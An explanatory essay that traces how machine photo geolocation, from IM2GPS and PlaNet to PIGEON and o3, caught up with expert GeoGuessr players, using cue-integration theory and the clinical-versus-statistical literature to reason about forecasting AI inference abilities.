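# When AI passes expert humans at reading weak cues, and what this says about forecasting other hidden inferences

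## What is a cue-integration task, and why use one to forecast AI?

Photo geolocation is working out where a photograph was taken using only what the picture shows. It helped to discredit Frederick Cook, who claimed the first ascent of Denali in 1906 and offered a photograph of the summit as proof. The photograph turned out to show a different mountain (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026, *GeoRC*). Investigative journalists now use the same skill to check pictures, and since 2013 an online game, GeoGuessr, has made it a sport with ranked players and a world championship. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since 2008, and their best systems now perform at about the level of the best players. This history may help us estimate when AI systems will overtake people at other judgements that rest on many small clues.

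Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, shows how an expert works out where a photograph of a country road was taken. A house in the distance has white walls and a red hipped roof, one that slopes down on all sides, which he takes as a sign of Spain or Portugal. The trees look like eucalyptus, which narrows the search to northern Portugal or the neighbouring Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts are flat and wide, a type common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chooses Galicia. The example comes from Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, in which Casapu explains that he works from the top down. He starts with roads and electricity poles, because these often stay the same throughout a country, and turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture once he has identified the country.

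The roof, the trees and the signposts in a photograph are cues to where it was taken. A cue is an observable feature that makes some answers more likely than others, and a weak cue shifts the odds only a little. Cue integration means combining many cues into one judgement, ideally weighting each by how informative it is. Working out the location is a latent inference, which means inferring a fact that the input does not state. Radiologists make latent inferences when they read a scan, and so do forensic examiners when they decide whether two photographs show the same face.

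How weak a cue is depends on which answers are still possible. The red roof is good evidence for Spain over Norway but almost worthless for choosing between Spain and Portugal, where the signposts matter most. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 written explanations from Casapu and two other top players, covering 500 scenes. In most of them, the player first narrows the scene to a broad area, then uses finer cues to distinguish places within it. The players cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, then vegetation and architecture. In one typical explanation, a player notes that short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap occur in Austria and the countries of the former Yugoslavia. That leaves half a dozen or so candidates, so the player needs another cue to choose among them.

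### How weak cues add up

Suppose that only Spain and Portugal remain and that both are equally likely. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how many times more probable the cue is under one answer than under the other. If flat, wide signposts were twice as common along Spanish roads as along Portuguese ones (an invented figure), their likelihood ratio would be 2, and seeing them would move the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. Bayes' rule extends this to any number of cues:

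odds afterwards = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

This simple form of the rule holds when the cues are independent, meaning that within each country, seeing one cue does not change the chance of seeing another. Starting from even odds, a single cue with a likelihood ratio of 2 leaves a one-in-three chance of error. Ten independent cues, each with that ratio, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, to 1,024 to 1.

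Real cases are harder for two reasons. First, a photograph may come from any of a thousand regions, not just two. If all are equally likely at the start, the odds against the right one are 999 to 1, and ten cues that are each twice as likely there as in any other region bring the odds only to about even. Ten more would bring them to roughly 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Second, cues sometimes mislead. If a feature occurs in two thirds of Spanish scenes and one third of Portuguese ones, its presence doubles the odds on Spain and its absence halves them. With ten such features, a typical Spanish scene has seven and lacks three, which leaves odds of 2⁴, or 16 to 1. The odds would reach 1,024 to 1 only if the scene had all ten.

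Psychologists use a measure that averages over this luck. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a judge separates two possibilities: the distance between their average signals, in units of noise. Picture each cue as a noisy reading on a dial whose average is a little higher in Spain than in Portugal. With a d′ of 0.5, the averages lie half a unit of noise apart, and a judge who has only this cue gets 60% of balanced two-way choices right. Now add up the readings of n equally good, independent cues. The distance between the two totals grows n-fold, but the noise grows only by the square root of n, because random errors partly cancel. The ratio of the two, the combined d′, therefore grows by the square root of n. For cues of unequal strength the best policy is to weight each in proportion to its own d′, and the sensitivities then add in squares:

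d′ = √(d₁′² + d₂′² + … + dₙ′²)

Four cues with a d′ of 0.5 each give a combined d′ of 1, sixteen give 2 and thirty-six give 3. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, the share of correct answers is the area under the curve below d′/2, which is 69%, 84% and 93% respectively. Each added cue helps less than the one before. The first four raise accuracy nineteen percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the last twenty add nine.

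The gains shrink much faster when the cues' errors are correlated. The white walls and the red roof in the Galician photograph belong to one house and one building tradition, so a judge who has noticed the roof learns little from the walls. For n equally strong cues whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the combined sensitivity is d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)). The table compares independent cues with cues that have a modest correlation of 0.25.

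| Cues, each with d′ 0.5 | Combined d′, independent | Correct | Combined d′, correlation 0.25 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.76 | 65% |
| 16 | 2.00 | 84% | 0.92 | 68% |
| 36 | 3.00 | 93% | 0.96 | 68% |

With that correlation, adding more cues can never raise the combined d′ above 1, which four independent cues would reach. A judge who overlooks the correlation and multiplies the likelihood ratios also becomes far too confident.

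The information in the input limits how accurate any judge, human or machine, can be. A photograph of open sea under a grey sky fits thousands of places about equally well, and no amount of skill or computing will tell them apart. Sharper pictures and wider views raise the limit. Learning doesn't raise it, but it can bring a judge closer to it, because a picture may contain regularities that nobody has noticed yet. If the best experts already work close to the limit, a machine can pass them only by a small margin.

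### Why people find cues better than they combine them

The standard framework for studying such judgements is the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He took the image of a lens from his colleague Fritz Heider and used it to describe visual perception (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*). The hidden fact is on one side of the lens, the person's judgement is on the other, and the cues are between them. Each cue has a true strength of association with the fact and a weight in the person's judgement, and accuracy depends on how well those weights match the true strengths. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical work. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between estimated and tested IQ was 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a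 perfect one.

In the 1960s psychologists turned the picture into an equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the fact and the best weighted sum of the cues. It is the ceiling, at least for judges who simply add up the listed cues. G, or matching, measures how closely the judge's weights agree with the best ones. Rₛ, or consistency, measures how reliably the judge applies the same weights from case to case. The last term, which contains C, captures valid knowledge that the weighted sums leave out, such as unlisted cues or informative combinations of cues.

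In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) applied the equation to 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. Average accuracy was 0.55. Task predictability averaged 0.79, matching 0.81 and consistency 0.80, so people lost about as much accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently as by choosing the wrong ones. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in simpler ones (0.88), and a street scene has dozens of cues.

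The equation implies that if a judge's main fault is inconsistency, a formula that applies the judge's average weights consistently should beat the judge. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this with 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 psychiatric patients as more or less likely to be psychotic or neurotic, using eleven scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists did in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of comparisons. The margins were small, though, about 0.03 on average. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed the inconsistency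 just as well, and a formula fitted to the averaged ratings did slightly worse than the averaged ratings themselves.

Goldberg's data also show part of the human range on a single task, which is the span of performance from an untrained person to the best human expert. His judges were all clinical psychologists, of varying training and experience, so they cover only the upper part of that range. The percentages in the table are his correlations converted to the balanced two-way choice used above. They are approximate because the conversion assumes that ratings follow a bell curve within each group of patients.

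| Judge or formula | Correlation with diagnosis | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 | 56% |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 61% |
| Average of all 29 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 | 66% |
| Simple formula from five scores | 0.44 | 69% |
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.46 | 70% |

The simple formula adds three of the questionnaire scores and subtracts two others. It beats all 29 psychologists, but it beats the best of them by only about three percentage points, because no weighted sum of the eleven scores could do much better. The gap between the worst and best psychologists is more than three times as large. On a task like this, a slowly improving machine would score within the range of human experts for most of its history, and its final lead would look small.

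Paul Meehl opened the general dispute over experts and formulas in 1954, before Goldberg's paper, with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' intuitive judgements with statistical rules. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Meehl's book covered 20 studies and concluded that the rules made better decisions. A later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, covering 136 studies in medicine and psychology, found that statistical methods were typically at least as accurate as people, though in some cases people did as well or better. Kaufmann and Wittmann analysed 35 studies of formulas that copy a human judge. The formulas did better than the judges overall, and they found no clear sign that experts did better against the formulas than novices did.

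*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it, an explanation that has held up well. Its most striking evidence is that the weights given to the cues hardly need to be right. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of future graduate students correlated 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, so the exact gap is unreliable.) The mathematics of sensitivity (d′) helps explain the result. Two independent cues with a d′ of 1 and 0.5 give a combined d′ of 1.12 with ideal weights and 1.06 with equal ones. Bad weights reduce accuracy only slightly as long as each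 cue counts in the right direction and the judge applies the same rule every time.

Dawes also describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded a list of features on each slide and then rated overall severity. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them. The doctors had noticed useful information on the slides but failed to combine it into an accurate rating.

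Experts can reasonably reply that they find cues no formula lists. Dawes knew of no study in which clinical judgement beat the statistical method when both used the same codable inputs, but experts point out that real cases do not arrive as eleven scores on a sheet. Karelaia and Hogarth found some support for the experts. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find or read the cues themselves reached an average accuracy of 0.62, against 0.46 for judges who were given the values. The C term was also larger when judges gathered their own cues, which suggests that they used information the researchers had left out of the formula. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, polygraph examiners also did better than the formulas that copied them, as did managers who predicted the success of life insurance salesmen.

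This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tasks in which people find their own cues differ from the others in many ways and may simply be easier. In several of the early comparisons, the clinician also had all the data used in the formula, and more, and still did no better. But the reply is right about what formulas lacked. By 1954, a formula could combine cues better than a specialist, but only after a specialist had examined the patient or the slide and written the cues down, because no machine could find them. If Dawes was right about where human skill lies, the progress since then has mostly been in machines learning to find cues, and when they pass the experts depends on how fast they learn to do this.

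### Why such tasks suit forecasting

The inferences that matter most for AI safety are hard to measure. Nobody ranks people by how well they can tell who wrote an anonymous text, and it is unclear what human performance would mean when the task is for an AI system to work out whether it is being tested. A forecaster who wants to know how fast such abilities grow, and whether they arrive with any warning, needs to study a similar ability that has been better documented.

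Photo geolocation is unusually easy to score. Every answer is a pair of coordinates, so no panel has to decide who was right, and errors can be measured in kilometres. In medicine, confirming what a scan shows may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. Geolocation players are also already ranked by skill. In the study by Talreja and colleagues, Casapu had won the world title, and the other two players belong to GeoGuessr's Champion Division, the top 0.01% of players. This makes it fairly clear who the best humans are, whereas Goldberg could identify his best psychologist only because he already had the diagnoses. Machine results go back to a system called IM2GPS in 2008 and cover several generations of methods, up to today's general-purpose models, which is long enough to see whether progress came steadily or in a jump.

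These players are also a tougher standard than most of the experts in the older literature. Goldberg imagined a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to the callers. A GeoGuessr player sees the true location after every guess, thousands of times, and can study other players' lists of the bollards and road markings found in each country. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges with a chance to learn a task reached an accuracy of 0.60, against 0.44 for those without. Knowing the outcomes did not measurably help them, but information about how the cues relate to the answer did, and the players' lists provide that kind of information. We therefore shouldn't assume that a world champion combines cues as badly as a clinician of the 1950s.

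The skill is also hard to write down as rules, which makes it comparable to reading an author's style or noticing that a situation seems staged. Talreja and colleagues had their three experts explain the same 150 scenes and scored how far the explanations agreed, on a scale where a paraphrase gets 98 out of 100. The experts averaged 57 against one another, although each named the right country at least 90% of the time. They disagreed partly because they did not try to list every cue. But the disagreement also fits what Brunswik called vicarious functioning, in which one cue can stand in for another. A player who misses the poles, for example, may identify the same country from the soil. A program that copied any one player's rules would therefore use only a fraction of the cues in the picture. Machines have had to learn the task from examples, and they would have to learn the inferences that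 concern safety researchers the same way.

This choice biases the evidence towards early success, because exact answers and millions of labelled pictures make a task convenient both for forecasting AI and for training it. AI may well take longer to pass experts on tasks with few labelled examples.

### What counts as passing the best humans

Claims that a machine has passed the best humans can mean any of three things, and the dates may lie years apart.

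The weakest is one win, where a system beats a top expert in a match or on a small set of cases. This shows that the machine is close to the expert's level, but not that it is better, because chance plays a large part in short contests. A machine that wins only 40% of single rounds will still win a best-of-five match about one time in three.

A machine has a reliable lead when it comes out ahead over many cases and against several of the best people. Showing this takes more data than most demonstrations provide. If a system's true win rate against a champion is 55%, the test needs roughly 400 rounds before the usual 95% margin of error excludes an even contest. When both sides score closer to the maximum, the true difference between them is smaller and the test has to run longer.

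A lead under equal conditions also requires that both sides get the same picture, the same time and the same aids. Differences can favour either side. A player racing the clock may miss a distant road sign that a minute's study would have revealed, and a machine may have trained on pictures of the streets in the test. In the comparison by Talreja and colleagues, the people had an advantage because they sometimes used the game's compass to work out the hemisphere, while the models had only the image. Their three experts did well against the models they tested, but the developers of PIGEON, a system built for working out where photographs were taken, had reported in 2023 that it outperformed the best players. Talreja and colleagues call the difference between people and machines small and suspect that its direction depends on how the experimenter sets up the contest.

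## How did purpose-built systems catch up with the best players at placing photographs?

James Hays reported in 2009 that machines placed photographs better than people, and a team with two Google researchers reported the same in 2016. Neither result involved expert players. Hays was working four years before the game GeoGuessr existed, and the 2016 team tested people who were well travelled. In 2023 a purpose-built system, meaning a model trained for one task, beat some of the best players.

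### Looking for a similar photograph

IM2GPS, which Hays and Alexei Efros built at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008, estimated where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture in its collection and giving that picture's coordinates. *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization* (Hays and Efros, 2015) explains that the collection held 6.5 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, all with both GPS coordinates and a place name. Requiring a place name helped exclude pictures of subjects such as pets, which people may geotag but rarely label with a location. The program compared pictures using 16-by-16-pixel miniatures, the mix of colours and textures, the angles and lengths of straight lines, and the rough layout of ground, sky and upright surfaces.

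Hays and Efros tested the program on 237 photographs, only about 5% of which showed a recognisable tourist site. It came within 200 km of the true location for 16% of the photographs and within 750 km for 25%. Some of its matches were badly wrong, such as when it rated the Sydney Opera House as similar to a hotel in Mississippi (Carnegie Mellon, 2008). Its accuracy improved with more data. With 90 pictures to search, it did no better than chance, but with the full collection it came within 200 km 16 times as often as chance.

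Better measurements and a learning step that chose among groups of similar pictures then doubled the share of photographs placed within 200 km to 32%. Hays (2009), in *Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision*, also measured how well people placed photographs and concluded that his algorithms were significantly better. That may well have been true of the people he tested, but nobody yet practised the skill as a sport. About half of the program's successes also came from finding another picture of the same place rather than from weighing weak cues. The other half came from looser similarities in landscape or architecture.

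### Choosing among 26,263 cells

In *PlaNet*, Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) replaced the search for a similar picture with a choice among map cells. They divided the Earth into cells, splitting any with more than 10,000 training photographs and dropping any with fewer than 50. This left 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in the countryside, with none in the open ocean. They then trained a neural network on 91 million photographs to estimate the probability that a photograph was taken in each cell. The network could therefore give a photograph of a fjord high probabilities in both Norway and New Zealand.

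The network also learned which features of a picture to use, whereas Hays and Efros had chosen their measurements by hand. The difference shows in the median error, the distance from the true location within which half of the guesses fall. For famous buildings, PlaNet's median error was 75 km, slightly worse than the improved IM2GPS's 61 km. But PlaNet reduced the error from 3,375 km to 213 km for city scenes without a landmark, and from 5,701 km to 1,803 km for natural scenes. Almost all the progress was therefore on pictures with only weak cues. Some of it may have come from data alone, since PlaNet trained on 14 times as many pictures as IM2GPS could search.

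Weyand and colleagues then tested PlaNet against ten well-travelled people in GeoGuessr, which shows scenes from Google's Street View. Each person played five rounds and could not pan or zoom, so they saw the same picture as PlaNet. PlaNet won 28 of the 50 rounds. Its median error was 1,131.7 km, against 2,320.75 km for the people. It came within 750 km in 17 rounds, and the people did so in 11. Weyand and colleagues called its performance "superhuman". They found the result more striking because people can read street signs, and because their subjects knew that Street View does not cover some countries, such as China.

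The conditions were unusually fair, but the claim was premature. PlaNet won 28 of 50 rounds, and a machine exactly as good as its opponents would do at least that well about one time in four. The gap in median error is more convincing, though it too rests on only 50 scenes. The bigger problem was that PlaNet's opponents were interested amateurs, far from the top of the human range. They had memories of places they had visited, but travel doesn't teach people which countries use which bollards. By 2016, some GeoGuessr players had been practising for three years.

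A year later, Vo, Jacobs and Hays returned to searching for similar pictures, but with features learned by a neural network. In *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era* (2017), they report placing 47.7% of the original test photographs within 200 km, compared with 37.6% for PlaNet. The test had only 237 photographs, so the lead was about 24 pictures.

### How PIGEON works

PIGEON combines both approaches, first choosing among cells and then searching for similar pictures within them. Haas, Skreta and Alberti (2023) began *PIGEON* as a class project at Stanford University. GeoGuessr's chief technology officer gave them a million locations from the game's competitive mode, and they sampled 100,000 of these. For each location they downloaded four Street View pictures, each facing a different direction, for a total of 400,000. That is less than half a percent of the number PlaNet learned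 from, but PIGEON builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions.

PIGEON's cells follow administrative borders. In PlaNet, which used square cells that ignored borders, one cell could include two kinds of road marking. Haas and colleagues started from small administrative districts and merged neighbours until each cell contained at least 30 training locations, preferring neighbours in the same state or province and never crossing a national border. They then split any cell that held a dense cluster of locations, such as a city, which gave 2,203 cells in total. Road markings tend to change at national borders, and many borders run along rivers or mountain ranges where soil and vegetation change too, so the pictures within one of PIGEON's cells have more cues in common.

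The next change was to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. An ordinary loss penalizes a guess in a neighboring cell as much as one on another continent. PIGEON's loss gives partial credit to other cells, with more for those closer to the true location. Haas and colleagues call this haversine smoothing, after the formula for distances on a sphere.

Before training PIGEON to choose cells, Haas and colleagues trained CLIP further on captions they generated from each location's coordinates. The captions named the place and gave facts such as its climate zone and which side of the road people drive on. To match these captions to pictures, the model has to learn the visible signs of climate and traffic, which human players also use. PIGEON's median error was 57.8 km without this pretraining, 49.4 km with captions that gave only the place, and 44.4 km with the full captions.

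A cell can be hundreds of kilometres wide, so guessing its centre would often be far off even when the cell is right. In its last step, PIGEON therefore searches each of its five most probable cells for the group of training locations whose pictures most resemble the new ones. It chooses among these groups using both the resemblance and the cell's original probability, then outputs the coordinates of the most similar training location in the chosen group.

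### What each part contributed

Haas and colleagues measured how much each part of PIGEON contributed by removing the parts one after another and testing the remaining system on 5,000 locations it had not trained on. The table lists their results in reverse order, so each row adds one part to the system in the row above.

| Part added | Median error (km) | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with rectangular cells and one view | 148.0 | 72.1% |
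| Partial credit for nearby cells | 131.1 | 74.7% |
| Four views in place of one | 60.8 | 87.6% |
| Retraining the last layer of CLIP | 61.8 | 87.9% |
| Extra outputs for climate, season and terrain | 60.6 | 88.0% |
| Cells that follow borders | 55.5 | 89.4% |
| Pretraining on captions | 50.0 | 91.1% |
| Comparison with known places | 45.5 | 91.8% |
| Leaving CLIP's last layer fixed after pretraining | 44.4 | 92.0% |

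The four views account for about two thirds of the total reduction in error. They give the system more cues to read, but don't improve how it reads them. A picture that shows only a hedge is hard to place without another that shows the road. Human players can already turn around in the scene, so adding the views mostly removed a disadvantage the system had.

The more sophisticated parts each cut the median error by only about 5 km, but together they cut the remaining error by a quarter. The comparison with known places helped most at close range, raising the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%. Retraining CLIP's last layer and adding the extra outputs made almost no difference. Because the parts overlap, the measured gain from each would change somewhat if they were added in a different order.

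### From kilometres to points

GeoGuessr converts the distance between guess and true location into a score from 0 to 5,000 points. Haas and colleagues worked out the approximate formula for the world map from recorded games. It can be written as

S = 5000 · exp(−10d / D)

where d is the error and D is a constant of about 14,920 km. An error of 70 km gives an exponent of −0.047 and about 4,770 points. An error of 207 km gives −0.139 and about 4,352 points. Tripling the error thus costs a good player less than a tenth of the score, and it takes roughly another 1,030 km of error to halve it. For a perfect score the guess need not be exact. Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, a test for AI models that imitates the game, awards all 5,000 points for any guess within 25 metres, and allows a wider margin on large maps.

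The formula makes strong players look closer in skill than they are, and a few wild guesses can affect the average score more than many small improvements. PIGEON's median error of 44 km corresponds to about 4,850 points, but its average score on the 5,000 test locations was 4,525, because the occasional guess on the wrong continent scores almost no points.

### Matches against ranked players

To test PIGEON against people, Haas and colleagues wrote a browser extension that played GeoGuessr's competitive duels automatically. PIGEON played 458 multi-round matches against opponents of all skill levels, who did not know they were facing a program. Its median error was lower than that of every group of players, including the Champion Division.

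The paper shows the results for each division in a chart. The AI company Anthropic gives the players' figures in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The last column of the table contains the result of applying the score formula to each median.

| Division | Median error (km) | Points for an error of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Champion | 151 | about 4,520 |
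| Master | 174 | about 4,450 |
| Gold | 1,714 | about 1,590 |

Gold players were about ten times as far off as Master players, while Champions were only 13% closer than Masters. Nearly all of the human range in this table is therefore between reasonably good players and Masters. A machine improving at a steady rate would take far longer to get from Gold to Master than from Master to Champion.

PlaNet's median error of 1,132 km was smaller than a Gold player's but more than seven times a Champion's. The comparison is rough, because the scenes differed and PlaNet saw only one view of each. But using four views instead of one cut PIGEON's error by a little more than half, and a similar gain would still have left PlaNet's error more than three times a Champion's.

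PIGEON and its opponents did not play under equal conditions. PIGEON saw four still pictures of the starting point, while its opponents could also move along the street to look for more clues, such as a signpost or a shopfront. But once one side has guessed, the other may have as little as 15 seconds left, so a program that answers quickly puts its opponent under pressure. The published results do not show whether the freedom to move or the time pressure mattered more.

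Recognising places from its training does not explain PIGEON's result, because Haas and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the locations in the live games lay within 100 metres of a training location. They argue that top players will have come across even more of the locations before. PIGEON did have the advantage of training on places from the game mode in which it competed, so it could learn what kinds of scenes the game tends to show, as regular players do. That advantage would disappear with ordinary photographs, and we cannot tell from these matches how PIGEON would compare with experts on those.

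Finally, Haas and colleagues challenged a leading professional, whom the project page for *PIGEON* (2024) identifies as Trevor Rainbolt. PIGEON won all six games. If the two were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64, and even if PIGEON won 60% of games on average, it would be less than 5%. So PIGEON was very probably well ahead of Rainbolt. He is only one opponent, but together with the results against the Champion Division, these wins amount to a reliable lead over top players on Street View scenes, though not under equal conditions. This lead came 15 years after IM2GPS and seven years after the first claim of superhuman performance by a neural network.

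### Ordinary photographs, 2016 to 2023

Haas and colleagues trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, to locate a single picture of any kind, since most photographs are not Street View scenes. They trained it on 4.2 million Flickr photographs and 340,000 pictures of landmarks. They did not test it against human players, but they compared it with earlier systems on several public photo sets. One of these, YFCC26k, contains Flickr pictures, including indoor shots, blurred images and close-ups that carry hardly any information about location. Their table gives the share of guesses within each distance of the true location.

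| System | Year | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 2016 | 4.4% | 11.0% | 16.9% | 28.5% | 47.7% | over 2,500 km |
| ISNs | 2018 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 19.0% | 31.9% | 50.7% | about 2,500 km |
| Translocator | 2022 | 7.2% | 17.8% | 28.0% | 41.3% | 60.6% | over 750 km |
| GeoDecoder | 2023 | 10.1% | 23.9% | 34.1% | 49.6% | 69.0% | about 750 km |
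| PIGEOTTO | 2023 | 10.5% | 25.8% | 42.7% | 63.2% | 79.0% | 333 km |

Each system improved on the one before at every distance, but the pace varied. The share of photographs placed within 750 km, roughly the right country, rose by 3 percentage points from 2016 to 2018, by 9 from 2018 to 2022, and by 22 between the 2022 system and PIGEOTTO. Forecasting the last gain from the first two would have been hard.

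The extra landmark pictures explain little of PIGEOTTO's lead. When Haas and colleagues trained it on the same Flickr collection as GeoDecoder, it still placed 62.6% of photographs within 750 km of where they were taken. They credit the system's overall design. But that design includes CLIP, which had already been trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, so PIGEOTTO may still have had broader training than GeoDecoder.

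Systems can also score well on the older photo sets partly by remembering places. In YFCC26k and three similar sets, between 58% and 77% of the test pictures were taken within 100 metres of a place in the Flickr training collection. In GWS15k, a newer set of Street View scenes, only 8% were. PIGEOTTO placed 65.7% of the GWS15k scenes within 750 km, compared with 26.9% for GeoDecoder, although PIGEOTTO had never trained on Street View. Its lead was largest on this set, where recognising a known place helped least, which is good evidence that it had become better at using general cues.

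On the original 237 photographs from 2008, however, GeoDecoder did better than PIGEOTTO, placing 69.0% within 200 km compared with 63.3%. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the set being small and containing only landmarks. The second explanation seems to conflict with what Hays and Efros reported when they built the set, which was that few of the photographs showed recognisable tourist sites. A more likely reason is that GeoDecoder was better at close range on these pictures, placing 22.1% within 1 km compared with PIGEOTTO's 14.8%.

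Purpose-built systems have kept improving. On IM2GPS3k, a larger successor to the 2008 test set, PIGEOTTO's median error was 147 km. *Pinpoint* (2026) reports 55 km for a system that compares a photograph with both other pictures and map coordinates. Matching pictures works better within 1 km and matching coordinates works better at the scale of regions and countries, but combining them beats either alone at every distance.

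## Have general-purpose models now passed the best human geolocators?

Since 2025, general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini have worked out where photographs were taken about as well as ranked GeoGuessr players, although nobody designed them for it. The best models of 2026 are probably at least as good as the top players on a typical photograph. But no study has shown them beating top players under equal conditions, and in the two studies that compared models with such players on the same scenes, the best players did better than the models.

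The skill surprised even specialists. James Hays, who built IM2GPS, told Georgia Tech that vision-language models are good at geolocation "right out of the box". His colleague Alan Ritter said OpenAI had played down privacy concerns about an earlier model, GPT-4 Vision, by saying it could recognise little beyond a city or a famous monument. Ritter and his colleagues found it could do much more.

### o3 and the rock pile

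AI geolocation drew wider attention in April 2025 with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3 had named the exact Californian beach in one of her photographs, which showed little more than sand, surf, a kite and a grey sky. Some readers suspected that it had used hidden location data in the file or saved information about where she lived.

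Scott Alexander tried to rule out such tricks in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He used one Street View scene and several of his own old photographs that were not online. He re-saved screenshots of them to remove any hidden data and flipped them left to right so that o3 could not easily match them to Street View. He also used Piper's long prompt, which has instructions to list what is visible before interpreting it, keep considering several candidate locations, and look for evidence against the leading one.

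| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Near the Texas–New Mexico border | The right plain, the Llano Estacado, with coordinates about 180 km off |
| Rocks and a homemade flag | Trail near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| Student's dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest of the United States |
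| Close-up of brown water | Mekong River, northern Thailand | Ganges, near Varanasi |
| Suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The lawn and river pictures contain so little information that failing to place them is almost no evidence about skill. When Alexander added that the river picture dated from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong from fourth place to first, though it chose a stretch far downstream of the true location. The miss on the house is more interesting, because that picture had plenty of cues. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street that o3 had chosen and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. American suburbs share so many features that cues which identify the country and the climate may still leave dozens of possible cities.

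The rocks in Nepal made the strongest impression, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* discusses a reader's explanation that makes the result less impressive. The reader suggested that anyone asked where a hiker might plant a flag among high, bare rocks would think of Everest, and Gorak Shep is on the trail to its base camp. Alexander replied that o3 had reasoned about that trail specifically. He then tried other vague mountain pictures. o3 recognised the slopes of Mount Fuji, but it mistook a stony path on Mount Olympus for somewhere in the American Midwest, and when given the full photograph it chose Mont Ventoux in France.

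Another reader ran o3 with the same prompt on ten of his own photographs. Four guesses landed within about 3 km of the true location, three were 230 to 760 km off, and three were on the wrong side of a continent or an ocean, including a scene in central Illinois that o3 placed in Japan. The median error was about 255 km. The ten guesses would have averaged about 3,200 points under the GeoGuessr formula, a poor result for a ranked player. The close guesses were mostly of places that many tourists photograph. Alexander found that this pattern best predicted o3's hits and misses, and it also fits the beach and the trail in Nepal. Other readers reported large errors on streets in Siberia and mountains in Kyrgyzstan.

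### A match against a Master

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the Champion Division, lost to o3 by 22,054 points to 23,179 over five Street View rounds, according to HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge*. Willison points out in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 guessed closer than Patterson in only two rounds and won because those two guesses were much better than his. A guess 380 km off loses about as many points as the margin of 1,125, so one unlucky round for Patterson could have decided the match.

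Patterson also planted false GPS coordinates for Bangkok in the image files. o3 rejected them because the picture showed a coffee-growing region in the Andes, which is good evidence that it was using the picture. It searched the web in two of the five rounds, though Patterson thought the searches mattered in only one. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Hasnain, 2025) quotes Patterson as rating o3 at his own level or better after about 20 rounds in all. He usually guessed in under two minutes, while o3 often took more than four.

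Alexander doubted that the match measured much. About half of Patterson's pictures had legible place names, and when Alexander tried them with no training, he often came within 10 to 50 miles. On pictures that easy, everyone scores near the maximum, so small differences in where players click decide the ranking. He also noted that Patterson had not used Piper's prompt, which she said improved o3's guesses considerably. So o3 beat one strong player, though not one of the very best, on a test too easy to show which of them was better.

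GeoBench, an earlier and broader test, draws its pictures from five maps made by the GeoGuessr community, including one of ordinary photographs that users uploaded. Models must give both coordinates and a country, according to Epoch AI. In spring 2025 the leading models were about equal to professional players on it, and which group ranked higher depended on whether one compared average or median scores. Among the models, a Gemini model led, ahead of o3.

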